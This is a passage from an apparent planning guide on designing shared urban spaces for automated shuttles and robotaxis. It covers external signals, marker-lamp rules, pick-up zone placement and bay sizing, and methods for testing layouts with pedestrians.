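A signal can also make people less careful. In one of the video surveys that Brill and colleagues reviewed, people reported feeling safer when the lights indicated that the vehicle would yield, even though its movement contradicted the signal. In other studies, people who had seen a signal fail trusted it much less afterwards. Operators therefore have to make sure that the lights always match the vehicle's braking.

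People understand instructions such as "walk" more readily than descriptions such as "braking", because they don't have to work out what the vehicle's state means for them. But an instruction to walk may be dangerous if a cyclist is overtaking the shuttle. In another virtual-reality study, messages including "After you" made some pedestrians step out without checking for other traffic, and so did "I will stop", although it only describes what the vehicle is doing. Habibovic and colleagues decided that their lights should show only what the vehicle intended to do. Brill and colleagues point out that Britain's Highway Code tells drivers not to beckon pedestrians across because of the danger from other traffic, and that an instruction could also make somebody liable if the pedestrian were hit. Designers should choose descriptions for shared spaces, because other vehicles and bicycles can come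 from any direction.

### One signal, many people

Brill and colleagues found that most studies had tested one vehicle with one pedestrian and little other traffic. In a square, everyone in view gets the same message. "Stopping" and "about to move" are true for all of them, but "I have detected you" may be true for the woman in front of the shuttle and false for the child behind her. This is a serious problem because people in the CityMobil2 survey very much wanted that message.

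A strip of lights around the vehicle could light up only on the side facing the person it has detected, but two people standing in the same direction would both see the signal. A beep is worse because people in every direction can hear it. Slowing for someone gives a similar message, and a person who misreads it is at least near a slower vehicle.

Several vehicles signalling at once is a problem only on busier streets. The average number of vehicles in a space is the number that enter per hour multiplied by the hours each one spends there. If each vehicle takes 108 seconds to get through, a dozen shuttles an hour means an average of 0.36 vehicles in the space, so people will usually see one signal or none. At 100 vehicles an hour the average is three, and at 200 it is six, so a pedestrian has to work out which signals concern them. Robotaxis from different companies may also use the same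 light to mean different things.

A signal at walking pace also has little time to be useful. With the braking assumed earlier for a shuttle with standing passengers, stopping from 10 km/h takes about 0.9 seconds, so a light that comes on with the brakes shows people something they will see for themselves within a second. If the shuttle instead starts slowing gently 8 metres away, it takes nearly six seconds to stop, giving people much longer to notice. This adds only about 2.4 seconds to the trip compared with braking at the last moment. For a slow shuttle, early braking is probably the better first improvement. Once the shuttle has stopped, a signal can then show what it is about to do next.

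### Whether to label the vehicle as automated

A label shows only whether the vehicle is driving itself. The usual proposal is a turquoise marker lamp that comes on whenever the automated system is driving. The German motoring club ADAC (2025) supports these lamps so that other road users know not to expect a response to gestures or eye contact. It wants the lamps to have the same colour and shape on all makes, to be visible from every side and to be well away from the indicators.

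The public tends to agree that automated vehicles should be identifiable. *Debate worth having should automated vehicles hide in plain sight*, a blog post by the mapping company HERE, reports a survey in which 87% of about 4,800 people in Britain said it must be clear to others when a vehicle is driving itself. Experts were more divided in a shorter survey, where nearly half agreed and almost a third thought such vehicles should not be identified. In a Chinese survey of 4,865 people, 83.6% favoured marker lamps but only 26.1% were willing to accept a higher price for the car, according to a November 2026 summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules.

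Carmakers oppose making the lamps compulsory. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48*, their international association OICA argued in April 2026 that nobody had shown a net safety benefit in real traffic. OICA also warned that labels could attract attacks and cargo robbers, and that people could fit false ones. The attacks on Waymo cars in San Francisco show that the risk of attack is real, but those cars were already easy to recognise, so a lamp would have made little difference.

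HERE also objects that a label might suggest that other road users, instead of the manufacturer, are responsible for looking out for the vehicle. In the Chinese survey, 72.3% of pedestrians said they hesitated on seeing an automated vehicle, and 78.1% of cyclists agreed that they would slow down. If people behaved this way in a shared square, a label would help the vehicle get through by making everyone else more cautious, which is the opposite of what the square is for. People who have learned that the vehicle always stops might instead step out in front of it. The survey relies on what people said, and most had little experience with automated vehicles, so the hesitation could fade.

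A label is more useful on some vehicles than others. BSI's *Road vehicles ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles* assumes that people will recognise vehicles built only for automated driving by their distinctive look. This is a fair assumption for most shuttles but less certain for a robotaxi based on an ordinary car. A label is most useful on a private car that can be driven by either its owner or its software, because it looks the same from outside either way. *ADS Marker Lamps*, a paper on customer research at Mercedes-Benz, describes the lamps as a way to show this kind of part-time automation. A council that admits only a shuttle has less need for the lamps.

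### The rules in 2026

As of late November 2026, the United Nations regulation on marker lamps for automated vehicles was still a draft. Around 2022, the UN forum where governments agree vehicle standards had leaned against requiring extra lights, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2025, *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), from the forum's task force on signals for automated vehicles (TF AVSR), outlined a separate regulation for the lamps. France and Japan wanted the lamps to be visible from all sides, to pedestrians as well as the police. Japan also wanted the lamp regulation ready by mid-2026, in time for the new UN regulation on automated driving. The forum adopted the automated driving regulation in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), but the lamp regulation was not ready.

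GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (June 2026), a specification drafted by a group of lighting experts, describes turquoise lamps at the front and rear. Side lamps would be compulsory only on some vehicles. The lamps would switch on automatically, with no manual control. Side lamps matter more in a square than on a road, because people in a square approach from every direction.

Under the draft, the lamps would come on only in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain's representative reserved its position at an earlier session, and that in the October 2026 talks Japan asked for a quick finish while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the colour. TF AVSR's *Status Report* also lists a possible conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic among the open questions.

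Manufacturers can follow SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), a voluntary engineering standard first issued in 2019. In the United States, the vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA announced in 2025 that it would amend its lighting standard to suit vehicles without manual controls. Robotaxis may not carry marker lamps, and the law may not allow them, so a council should check the national rules before it asks an operator to fit them.

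If a steady turquoise lamp comes to mean only that a vehicle is automated, some pedestrians in shared spaces may still take it as permission to cross. Many of the light signals in the Coventry review were cyan, which is close to turquoise, and several used it to show that the vehicle would yield. In one online survey, people felt as safe with a cyan display as with a green one. An operator that uses both a turquoise lamp and a yielding signal should give the yielding signal another colour and a clearly different shape.

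### When a signal can replace part of the street

A signal on the vehicle can replace something built into the street if people need the information only while the vehicle is there and everyone who needs it can see or hear the vehicle in time. The clearest example is a signal that a waiting shuttle is about to move, since nothing on the ground can show this. On a wide pedestrian street with a few slow shuttles, indicators and early braking may also be enough for people to cross without marked crossings, as long as blind people still have a tactile crossing where the shuttle always stops.

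A signal on the vehicle cannot replace markings or furniture that help people before the vehicle arrives, for example when they are choosing a café table. It also cannot replace a safe speed or a clear sight line at a corner, because a person stepping out from behind a van sees the light and the vehicle at the same time. If human drivers also use the street, people cannot rely on the automated vehicles' signals to judge the rest of the traffic, so crossings have to work for both automated and human-driven vehicles.

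A council can require a shuttle operator to use certain lights and sounds, and to take the vehicle out of service when they fail. It usually doesn't have such an agreement with every robotaxi company whose cars might drive through, and it may not find out when one of them changes its signals. Before leaving out a kerb, line or crossing because vehicles will signal, a designer can check whether anyone would be in danger if the signals were off. If so, it should stay.

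## Placing and marking pick-up zones

Unlike a signal on the outside of a vehicle, a marked pick-up zone shows where vehicles stop even when none is in sight. Engineers have already fixed a shuttle's stops on its map, so the council only needs to mark them on the ground. A robotaxi can stop wherever its software finds room, so the council and the operator first have to agree how far to restrict where it stops.

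### Stopping anywhere

Ride-hailing drivers normally pull up wherever the passenger asks. If robotaxis did the same in a square, passengers would walk only a few metres to meet them. But passers-by would not know where one might stop, which is why one interviewee in the Sydney pod study wanted a pick-up area.

Disabled passengers benefit most from a short walk to the car, but they also depend most on where it stops. The ground may slope, or a bench may stand where the ramp needs to go. A blind passenger has to find the car by ear, and it stops in a different position each time.

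### Unmarked points that the software chooses

Waymo tells riders that its cars choose pick-up and drop-off points they can navigate well, which may differ from where a human driver would stop. Roadworks, traffic, parking rules, parked cars or pedestrians can keep a car from stopping at the exact spot requested. The app then gives the rider a walking time and directions. On its *Accessibility features* page, Waymo offers a setting that brings the car to the rider's side of the street, but warns that some riders may still have to walk for a few minutes. A three-minute walk at a normal pace covers about 250 metres, most of the 300-metre street in the earlier example.

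That setting only makes sense on a street with two sides. In an open square, a passenger who cannot safely cross the vehicles' route needs to ask for a specific pick-up point.

The chosen point appears only on the passenger's phone, so passers-by can't tell where the car will stop. The point can also move. InsideEVs' *‘Completely Drove Straight Past Us’* describes a man whose Waymo changed its pick-up point four times late one night. One anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, but Waymo lists pedestrians among the obstacles that can move a pick-up point, so the point may move more often in a crowded square.

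A rider who can't find the car can make it honk. This could help a blind passenger, but other people in the square may take the honk as a warning.

An operator could limit its cars to the same few pick-up points, and regular visitors would learn them even without markings. The council could then mark the points that had worked well.

### Marked zones only

If vehicles may stop only in marked zones, the council can choose level ground and leave room for a ramp, but most passengers have to walk further.

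| | Anywhere | Unmarked points | Marked zones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a passer-by can tell | Nothing until the vehicle slows | Nothing until the vehicle slows | Where vehicles stop, but not when |
| What a waiting passenger can tell | That the car is coming to them | A point on a phone map, which may move | Where to stand |
| What a disabled passenger can count on | A short walk | Perhaps a shorter walk on request | Step-free boarding, if the council has built it |
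| Walk within a 300-metre street | A few metres | Often short, sometimes a few minutes | 75 metres on average with one central zone |

The last figure is based on passengers starting from random points along the street. Those furthest away walk 150 metres, which takes about 1 minute 50 seconds at a normal pace and more than three and a half minutes at the slower pace of 0.7 metres per second. Two zones, one 75 metres from each end, halve both distances.

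A pick-up zone at each end of the street gives the same average and longest walks as a single zone in the middle, and robotaxis don't have to enter the street. This arrangement is better for most passengers, but people who cannot walk 150 metres still need a vehicle to come closer, so the council could keep one central bay for them.

### The Seattle experiment

The best evidence on marked zones concerns ride-hailing cars with human drivers. For *Testing Curbside Management Strategies to Mitigate the Impacts of Ridesourcing Services*, Ranjbari, Machado-León and colleagues (2021) filmed three block faces (each one side of a street between two junctions) near Amazon's offices in Seattle.

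The researchers filmed for a week in each of three phases. In the first, from 3 to 7 December 2018, the only passenger loading zone was 20 feet (6 metres) long. The city then turned paid parking into loading zones on weekday mornings and late afternoons, bringing the total to 274 feet (84 metres), and let food trucks use the space between those hours. The researchers filmed again from 17 to 21 December. On 24 December, Uber and Lyft added geofencing, a software limit on where cars stop, which directed drivers and passengers to set points on each block. The last week of filming was 7 to 11 January 2019.

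*Curb Allocation Change Project* (Goodchild, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2019), the final report on the experiment, gives the share of stops in the traffic lane. The table combines its figures with those of Ranjbari and colleagues.

| | Before | With new zones and geofencing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-ups in the traffic lane | 20% | 14% |
| Drop-offs in the traffic lane | 16% | 15% |
| Pick-ups and drop-offs per half hour | 8.7 | 13.9 |
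| Conflicts per pick-up or drop-off, morning | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Conflicts per pick-up or drop-off, afternoon | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The share of stops made in the lane fell, but the number probably rose. Before the change, 16 to 20% of the 8.7 stops per half hour were in the lane, or about 1.4 to 1.7. Afterwards, 14 to 15% of 13.9 were, or about 1.9 to 2.1. Ranjbari and colleagues suggest that geofencing may have drawn pick-ups in from nearby streets, which may have reduced in-lane stops on those streets. They had no comparison street, and the second week of filming ran up to Christmas.

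The researchers counted a conflict whenever a driver, cyclist or pedestrian had to change course because someone interrupted them. The small differences in the table were not statistically significant, and neither was any change in traffic speed. The researchers think this is because drivers on that street were already slow and used to cars stopping in the middle of it. People in a shared space may be just as used to this, so marked zones may not reduce conflicts there either. The stronger argument for marking zones is that people can see where vehicles will stop.

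Between 7 and 10% of drivers who arrived at an empty zone stopped in the lane instead. In the last phase, the share rose to 17% with one vehicle in the zone and 20% with two. A robotaxi should comply better than human drivers if its operator programs it to stop only in the zone, but it will also need somewhere to go when the zone is full.

Geofencing seems to have helped drivers and passengers find each other. In the last phase, 80% of pick-ups at the kerb took less than 3 minutes 18 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes 30 seconds in the first two phases. The share of passengers who rated their pick-up as good or better rose from 72% to 79%, although only 52 people answered the survey before the change and 64 after. Nearly half of respondents would otherwise have taken public transport, and about a third would have walked. A convenient zone may therefore bring more cars into a street designed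 to have fewer.

### Airport zones

Airports have gone furthest with fixed zones for robotaxis. On 3 September 2026, Amazon's Zoox began serving Las Vegas airport. According to KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers*, both terminals have designated pick-up and drop-off places, mostly on Level 0, and airport signs direct travellers to them. AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport* adds that the Zoox app also guides passengers there.

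Passengers of human-driven cars may have a longer route. For Uber and Lyft pick-ups at Terminal 1, Harry Reid International Airport's *Ride Share* page directs people to take a lift and cross a footbridge to a car park.

Zoox used fixed zones in the rest of Las Vegas from the start. InsideEVs reported in 2025 that passengers could get in and out only at designated places, including a few resorts and entertainment venues, where Zoox had staff to help them. A high street would need signs that passengers can follow without help from staff.

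Several identical vehicles may wait in one zone, so passengers also have to find the right one. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that riders can use the app to choose a light and a sound for their vehicle, similar to the colours on the Sydney pod. It also reports that Zoox's doors open only on the safest side of the street. In an open square, neither side is obviously safer unless the zone's layout puts the walking area on one side.

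At Phoenix airport, Waymo's cars stop at a numbered door on the outer kerb and can wait only four minutes, according to Waymo's *Phoenix airport service* page. In Seattle, 10% of pick-ups took longer than 4 minutes 41 seconds, so a limit like this would be too short for a fair number of ordinary passengers as well as people who walk slowly. San Francisco's airport makes an exception to its pick-up arrangements for people who request a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, who can be collected at the domestic terminals' kerb.

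Pick-up zones are easier to mark and manage at an airport than in a town square because nearly everyone at an airport is travelling and looking for signs, and the airport controls which companies may use the kerb. When Zoox began serving Las Vegas airport, it was the only robotaxi company with permission to do so.

### Market Street

San Francisco's Market Street is a closer comparison for a town centre, because the city bars private cars from much of it but allows some robotaxis. Since 26 August 2025, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, has let Waymo and a limited number of Uber and Lyft luxury cars pick up and drop off passengers at seven loading bays. They could use the bays only at off-peak times until 15 December 2025, and can now use them at any hour, according to SFMTA's *Mid-Market Street Loading Evaluation*. Kirschbaum, the agency's director, said in *Market Street update* that new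 signs would allow three minutes for passenger loading and 30 for commercial loading. Taxis can also use the bays.

The companies have hardly used the bays. Streetsblog San Francisco's *SFMTA Board Must Close the Loophole in Car-Free Market Street* (2025) reports fewer than seven stops a day, or less than one per bay, during the first two months. SFist's *Lurie's Decision to Open Market to Waymo* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Waymo was not using the street for pick-ups or drop-offs, and Uber's luxury service was the only active user.

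SFMTA's early monitoring found no noticeable effect on public transport and a 10% rise in cycling. With so few stops, these figures show very little about how busy bays would affect either. The agency planned to publish the full results in autumn 2026, but its page still listed them as pending in late November.

Admitting some cars to the street may have confused other drivers. SFist reports that private cars were entering illegally, and that a status update to city supervisors linked this to the change. A council that lets robotaxis into a pedestrian street may have the same problem, because drivers see cars going in and assume they can follow. A sign at the entrance naming the permitted vehicles would help, as would a bollard that lowers only for them.

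### Waiting between trips

A robotaxi with no passenger has to wait somewhere, drive to a depot or keep moving. Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* (2026) reports a study's estimate that robotaxis drive roughly 45% of their distance empty, about the same share as ordinary taxis.

Researchers at the University of California's Irvine and Berkeley campuses simulated a ban on robotaxis waiting at the kerb between trips in San Francisco. The fleet had 1,700 cars serving 68,000 trips a day. When the cars could not wait, the software sent them on short extra trips around the places where it predicted demand, and the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day. Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, told Hubbard (2026), in *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*, that this was 60% more than when the cars could wait.

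An increase of 60% implies about 353,000 kilometres a day with waiting and 212,000 more without it, so letting cars wait cuts the total by about 38%, not by the 60% given in Hubbard's introduction. Kucera's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) gives a figure of more than 200,000 extra kilometres, which fits this reading. Waymo's policy research manager, Arielle Fleisher, wrote in Streetsblog USA's *We Have More in Common With Urbanists Than You Might Think* (2026) that waiting at the kerb cut empty distance by more than 60%. That can also be true, since empty distance excludes travel with passengers on board.

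The result depends heavily on what the cars do when they can't wait. The simulated cars circled, but an operator could park more of them off the street. Kucera points out that robotaxis can already park in San Francisco if they follow the rules and pay the fees, so the simulation models a ban that the city doesn't have. Waymo proposed the study and helped design the experiments, and Kucera says that it paid for them. Hyland says that the researchers made the final choices and that Waymo supplied no data beyond the rough size of its fleet. The direction of the effect is still not in much doubt, because cars that can't park have to drive somewhere else.

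Fleisher wants cities to issue permits for robotaxis to wait at the kerb, and argues that a waiting robotaxi brings more customers to local businesses than a parked private car. Kucera replies that an empty car outside a shop may be there only because the space was free, and that a company as valuable as Waymo should pay. The two positions are closer than they look, since Fleisher doesn't say the space should be free, and Kucera thinks a modest fee would still cost the operator less than driving around empty. Streetsblog USA's *We Must Price and Manage the Curb* (2026), an opinion article, also argues that cities should charge, and should start before fleets grow.

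The most useful finding for a shared space is that a more selective ban adds much less distance, so a council can bar empty cars from waiting in the square but allow it on ordinary streets nearby. Waymo says it limits itself to one waiting car per block face, but a square has no obvious block faces and other operators may not follow the same rule. The state, not San Francisco, licenses robotaxis, but a city can still use parking rules to control where they wait.

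### How many bays

If a zone has 40 pick-ups an hour and each car stays for 90 seconds, the cars need 3,600 seconds of bay time, which is one bay in constant use. One bay is still far too few, because cars don't arrive at even intervals.

If cars arrive at random and drive on when the zone is full, the Erlang B formula from telephone engineering gives the share of time that all *c* bays are full as (*a*^*c*/*c*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*c*/*c*!), where *a* is the average number of bays needed. With *a* = 1 and three bays, the zone is full (1/6) / (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or about 6%, of the time.

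This formula depends only on the average stay, so the Seattle data can test the 90-second figure. Half of the pick-ups there took less than 35 seconds, but 10% took more than 4 minutes 41 seconds. Fitting a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow pick-ups, to these two figures gives an average of about 130 seconds. The same method gives about 32 seconds for drop-offs. Ninety seconds is therefore reasonable for a mixture of the two but too short for pick-ups alone.

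In the last column of the table, stops still last 90 seconds, but six empty cars an hour also wait in the zone for 10 minutes each. Ten minutes is the average time that San Francisco's ride-hailing drivers park between passengers, according to a local study that Fleisher cites.

| Bays | Full, 90-second stops | Full, 130-second stops | Full, 90-second stops and six waiting cars |
|---|---|---|---|
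| 2 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 13% | 21% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |

With 40 pick-ups an hour and 90-second stops, two or three cars an hour will find all three bays full. Adding a fourth bay reduces this to about one car every hour and a half. Six cars an hour that each wait 10 minutes take up as much bay time as all 40 pick-ups, which is another reason to make waiting cars stop elsewhere.

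Cars arrive close together when a concert ends or a train comes in, so many more of them will find the zone full than if they arrived at random. A robotaxi operator can hold its cars outside the zone until a bay is free, but only if it knows which bays are occupied, including by other companies' cars. If the council shares that information, the zone can have fewer bays.

Building too many bays wastes space. Seattle's new zones had room for about 18 cars, but average occupancy rarely exceeded 20%, even at commuting times. Forty pick-ups an hour bring at least 40 vehicles into the shared space, more than three times the dozen shuttles in the earlier examples. If demand is that high, the zone should be at the edge of the shared space.

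### Where to put the zone

Weidig, Kanat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding needs and challenges with regard to pick-up and drop-off zones*, took 25 people with mobility disabilities around part of a university campus in Michigan. Nineteen used wheelchairs or scooters and six used walking aids. The participants ranked four possible pick-up points: a kerb across some grass, a junction, a bus stop and a car park.

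The grass was closest, but only one person ranked it first. The others generally preferred to travel further for firmer ground or less traffic. When asked to imagine heavy traffic, three-quarters of those who had chosen the junction switched, most often to the car park. Several people also worried about feeling rushed. A calm zone slightly further away may therefore suit disabled passengers better than one beside the vehicles' route, as long as the time limit isn't too short.

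The study gives no safe maximum distance, but 77% of participants (91% of men and 56% of women) said they would travel 110 metres from the pick-up point to wait at a covered bus stop in bad weather. All of them were able to take part in two hours of outdoor tests, so other people may manage less. Five of the six people with walking aids needed somewhere to sit, so a bench beside the zone could matter as much as a shorter walk.

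The ramp in the study was 1.78 metres long, and a wheelchair needs perhaps another 1.5 metres to turn onto it. On the 12-metre street from the earlier examples, a central shuttle lane leaves 4.45 metres on each side. A bay 2.5 metres wide reduces that to 1.95 metres, so an open ramp would reach almost to the wall, leaving no room to board or walk past. Such a street needs its zone at a wider point or just outside the entrance. Alternatively, a shuttle can stop in its own lane and open its ramp across the space beside it, since no other vehicle is likely to be waiting behind it.

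A level surface also makes the ramp steeper, because there is no kerb to raise its lower end. If the vehicle's floor is 30 centimetres high, a 1.78-metre ramp rises about 1 in 6 from flush paving but about 1 in 10 from a platform 12 centimetres high. A short raised platform with sloping ends would make boarding easier. It would also give blind passengers an edge well above the 60 millimetres that everyone detected in the laboratory, although people could trip over it if it stood on the main walking route.

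A zone on the main walking line causes problems even when nobody is using a ramp. Passengers waiting with luggage block the way, and a stopped car pushes people into the vehicles' route, as parked cars did on one of the Seoul streets. The zone should be to one side of that line and clear of doorways. A car can then stop parallel to the waiting passenger, as in the S-shaped approach the Sydney team recorded. On a narrow street, the council may have to remove some café tables to make room.

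Passengers also need to be able to reach the zone without crossing in front of other vehicles. In Seattle, 30 to 40% of ride-hailing passengers crossed the street away from a crossing during pick-up or drop-off, and people also crossed more at shuttle stops in La Rochelle. A zone on the same side as the main destinations avoids some of this. Where people have to cross, the zone should be near a tactile crossing, but far enough away that a stopped car doesn't hide someone stepping out.

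Passengers can find a visible zone, and drivers and sensors can detect the people waiting there. Trees or tall planters around it would give shade, but they could hide a child running towards the car. A lamp post or a single sign above head height marks the place without blocking the view. Numbered bays would help when several similar cars are waiting. In the Michigan study, 72% of participants preferred to identify their car by a large code of one number and one letter, and 4% by a number plate. Raised numbers on a post would let a blind passenger check the bay by touch.

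The route to the zone also has to stay open. When the researchers in Michigan blocked a dropped kerb, 46% of participants chose to use another one in the car park. This rose to 67% after the researchers pointed out all the possible routes. Some people had evidently not noticed the safer route, so a sign at the start of the step-free path may be as useful as one at the zone.

Even a well-placed zone fails if other vehicles fill it. Ranjbari and colleagues cite a Los Angeles study in which private cars overstayed in loading zones, which encouraged ride-hailing drivers to stop illegally. Software can keep a robotaxi out of a forbidden place, but it can't clear other vehicles from its bay. Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles* page explains that people drive those vehicles. A geofence may not stop these drivers from pulling up in the wrong place, so the council's signs and enforcement have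 to work for human drivers too.

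## Testing whether the layout works

A layout that looks clear on a drawing can still confuse people in the street, so a council should test it before laying permanent paving and again once vehicles are running. The tests are useful only if the council has something to compare the results with and has decided in advance which results would make it change the design.

### The order of work

1. Film the existing street on several days, at the hours when the vehicles will run. Count everyone who uses it, including people with canes, wheelchairs and prams.
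2. Write down what would count as failure, for example if fewer than half of passers-by can point to the shuttle's route.
3. Show two or more versions of the layout to people who use the street, in pictures or virtual reality, and drop the versions they misread.
4. Mark out the best version in temporary paint and run the vehicle there at its planned speed, with a steward on board.
5. Film again at the same hours after one month and after six, and after any software update that changes how the vehicle drives.
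6. Make the same counts on a similar street nearby that the council is leaving alone, as Lee and Kim did in Seoul, so that nobody mistakes a general change in traffic for an effect of the layout.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it is | How to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the four questions | Share of people who know whether automated vehicles use the street, where they go, who gives way and where they stop | Interview every fifth passer-by |
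| Yielding | Share of encounters in which the vehicle, or the pedestrian, lets the other go first | Observers in the street or people coding video |
| Hesitation | How often and how long people pause before crossing the vehicle's path | Walking speeds from video |
| Detours | Distance walked divided by the straight-line distance | Routes traced from a high camera |
| Time to collision | Time until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction | Positions and speeds from video |
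| Post-encroachment time | Gap between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it | Timings from video |

Interviewers should ask the four questions when no vehicle is in sight, because a passing shuttle reveals most of the answers. They can ask people to point to the route and the stops, then check the answers against the operator's map. Wrong answers matter more than "don't know", since someone who wrongly believes the shuttle will stop may step in front of it. With 100 interviews, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Street interviews miss people who have stopped using the space, so the council also needs to contact local groups of blind, disabled and older people.

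To count yielding, observers need a rule for when an encounter begins and ends. Madigan, Lee and Merat (2021), in *Validating a Methodology for Understanding Pedestrian – Vehicle Interactions*, divided each encounter at a junction in Leeds into an approach, which ended when the pedestrian reached the kerb, and a crossing. On a street without kerbs, observers can use the edge of the vehicle's path instead. Observers at the junction and people watching video coded the same 50 encounters using a list of 113 items, and agreed 82% of the time. But most items did not apply to most encounters, so two coders ticking items at random, at the same average rates, would have agreed about 71% of the time.

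The observers in the street recorded more about where people were looking, while the video coders could judge timing better because they could rewind. A council needs to record only a few things, such as who went first and whether anyone stopped or changed course. Two people should code the same sample of encounters to check that they agree on these.

Avignone, Bassani and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating unsignalized crosswalk safety in the age of autonomous vehicles*, set thresholds for hesitation that others can copy. They counted a stop when a pedestrian's speed fell below 0.3 metres per second, compared with a normal crossing speed of about 1.3, and a long stop when this lasted more than a second. People in a square also stop to talk or look at a phone, so coders there should count only stops by people heading for the path of an approaching vehicle.

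Walking diagonally across a square with 20-metre sides covers 28 metres, while walking along two sides covers 40, a detour ratio of 1.4. The coders should choose the start and end points before they watch the video, which the consultants in Ashford failed to do. Comparing people's routes with and without a vehicle present shows how much the vehicle changes them, and comparing routes in the old and new layouts shows the effect of the redesign.

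### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a shuttle at 10 km/h is 8 metres from someone standing in its path, the time to collision is 2.9 seconds. Coders recalculate it for every frame and keep the lowest value. Avignone and colleagues classed a lowest value of 3 seconds or more as no conflict, 1.5 to 3 seconds as a slight conflict and less than 1.5 seconds as a serious one. They note that researchers do not agree on the thresholds.

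A single time-to-collision threshold works badly partly because shuttles run at different speeds. With the braking and half-second delay assumed earlier, a shuttle carrying standing passengers at 10 km/h can still stop if the time to collision is 1 second. At 30 km/h it needs 1.9 seconds, so a threshold of 1.5 seconds is too short. A council should calculate the threshold from the speed its operator has agreed to.

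Time to collision is also undefined unless the vehicle and the person are on course to collide. A shuttle that passes 30 centimetres from someone's back is scored as no conflict, even though it may badly frighten them. Coders should therefore also record the closest distance. Distance also matters to passengers. In *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* (Petit, Charron and Mars, 2023), 27 people rode through a simulated shared space and turned a dial to show how likely a collision seemed. Their ratings depended mainly on the positions of the car and the pedestrian when they were close, and on how near they came.

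Post-encroachment time measures how narrowly two road users missed each other. If a pedestrian leaves a spot and the shuttle reaches it 2 seconds later, the value is 2 seconds. Avignone and colleagues counted anything up to 3 seconds as a conflict. But a driver who waits for someone to cross and then moves off can get the same value as one who narrowly misses them, so coders should note whether the vehicle had stopped.

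### What each test method can show

Photographs are cheap enough to show to hundreds of people, as the CityMobil2 researchers did. They can test what people think a marking means, but not whether anyone would notice a moving vehicle.

Filmed virtual reality shows a real street and a real vehicle, but the viewer can't walk around, and testing another layout means filming again. In simulated virtual reality, a designer can add a kerb, line or bay and keep everything else the same, and participants can walk in front of a vehicle without danger. Brill and colleagues warn that headsets make some people dizzy or sick. People also behave differently in a simulation, so *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing* combined a virtual test with a field test in a quiet area.

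In *Context-Based Interface Prototyping*, Hoggenmueller, Tran and colleagues (2021) showed 42 people the Sydney pod's three scenes. Each person first saw them as a 360-degree film or a computer-made copy in a headset, or as an ordinary video. People felt most present in the 360-degree film, but their trust in the pod and their ratings of the experience did not differ significantly between versions. With about 14 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only very large differences. In interviews, people who had seen different versions commented on different things, including how real the pod's behaviour seemed, and this affected how they judged its lights. A designer who wants comments on distance or position should therefore use a headset rather than a flat video.

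When no automated vehicle is available, researchers can hide the driver of a real, moving vehicle and watch how people behave around it. In *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving* (Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler, 2020), participants stood at the side of a shared space as an apparently automated car approached from the left, and pressed a button once they thought they knew whether it would let them cross. The researchers ran the same test with a hidden driver (34 people), in virtual reality (37) and with films of both setups (46). The car signalled what it would do only by changing speed, in either a clear or an ambiguous way. The table shows how often people misread it.

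| What the car did | Hidden driver | Virtual reality | Film of the hidden-driver car | Film of the virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way, clearly | 0% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Gave way, ambiguously | 77% | 30% | 62% | 64% |
| Went first, clearly | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Went first, ambiguously | 71% | 41% | 32% | 28% |

All four methods distinguished clear driving from ambiguous driving, but their error rates for ambiguous driving were very different. A designer can therefore use a cheap film to test whether people understand a design, but not to estimate how many people in the street will get it wrong. Participants' average age was 41 in the hidden-driver test and 27 in virtual reality, which may explain part of the difference in error rates.

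The task mattered as much as the equipment. In virtual reality, the same 37 people also did a version in which they walked across when they thought it was safe, instead of pressing a button. Errors in front of the ambiguous car fell from 30% to 3% when it gave way and from 41% to 5% when it went first. People probably guess early when they press a button and wait for better evidence when they have to walk, so a test of a crossing should have people walk across.

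### A hidden-driver shuttle built for testing

Researchers at Dortmund have built a hidden-driver shuttle as a general test vehicle, which Dargahi Nobari, Motal and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform*. The shuttle is electric, 6.9 metres long and has nine passenger seats. A wall separates the driver from the passengers, and three screens on the wall show the passengers the road ahead. For ethical reasons, the researchers tell passengers that a driver is on board.

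Displays on all four sides can show people outside what the shuttle is about to do or when it will leave. Cameras and laser scanners track people around it, and a thermal camera monitors the door. The team has also built a stationary copy of the shuttle in a laboratory, with a mock bus stop, where they can repeat the same scene for many participants.

This equipment is suitable for studying how people use a pick-up zone, such as where they wait, whether they find the door and whether they understand a departure signal. A council could try a bay in the laboratory first and then in the street. The shuttle can't show whether an automated vehicle would yield, because a human driver may brake, steer and judge gaps differently. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues say it is unsuitable for testing the safety of automated driving.

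The researchers have so far reported two studies of passengers, with 4 and 16 people. The larger one took place in the stationary copy. The wall in the moving shuttle hides the driver only from people inside, so for a test with pedestrians, the researchers would also have to hide the driver from people on the street.

Only video of the real service shows what the operator's software does and how people's habits change. It doesn't show why people acted as they did, so the council still needs interviews.

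### Oslo: five cameras on one route

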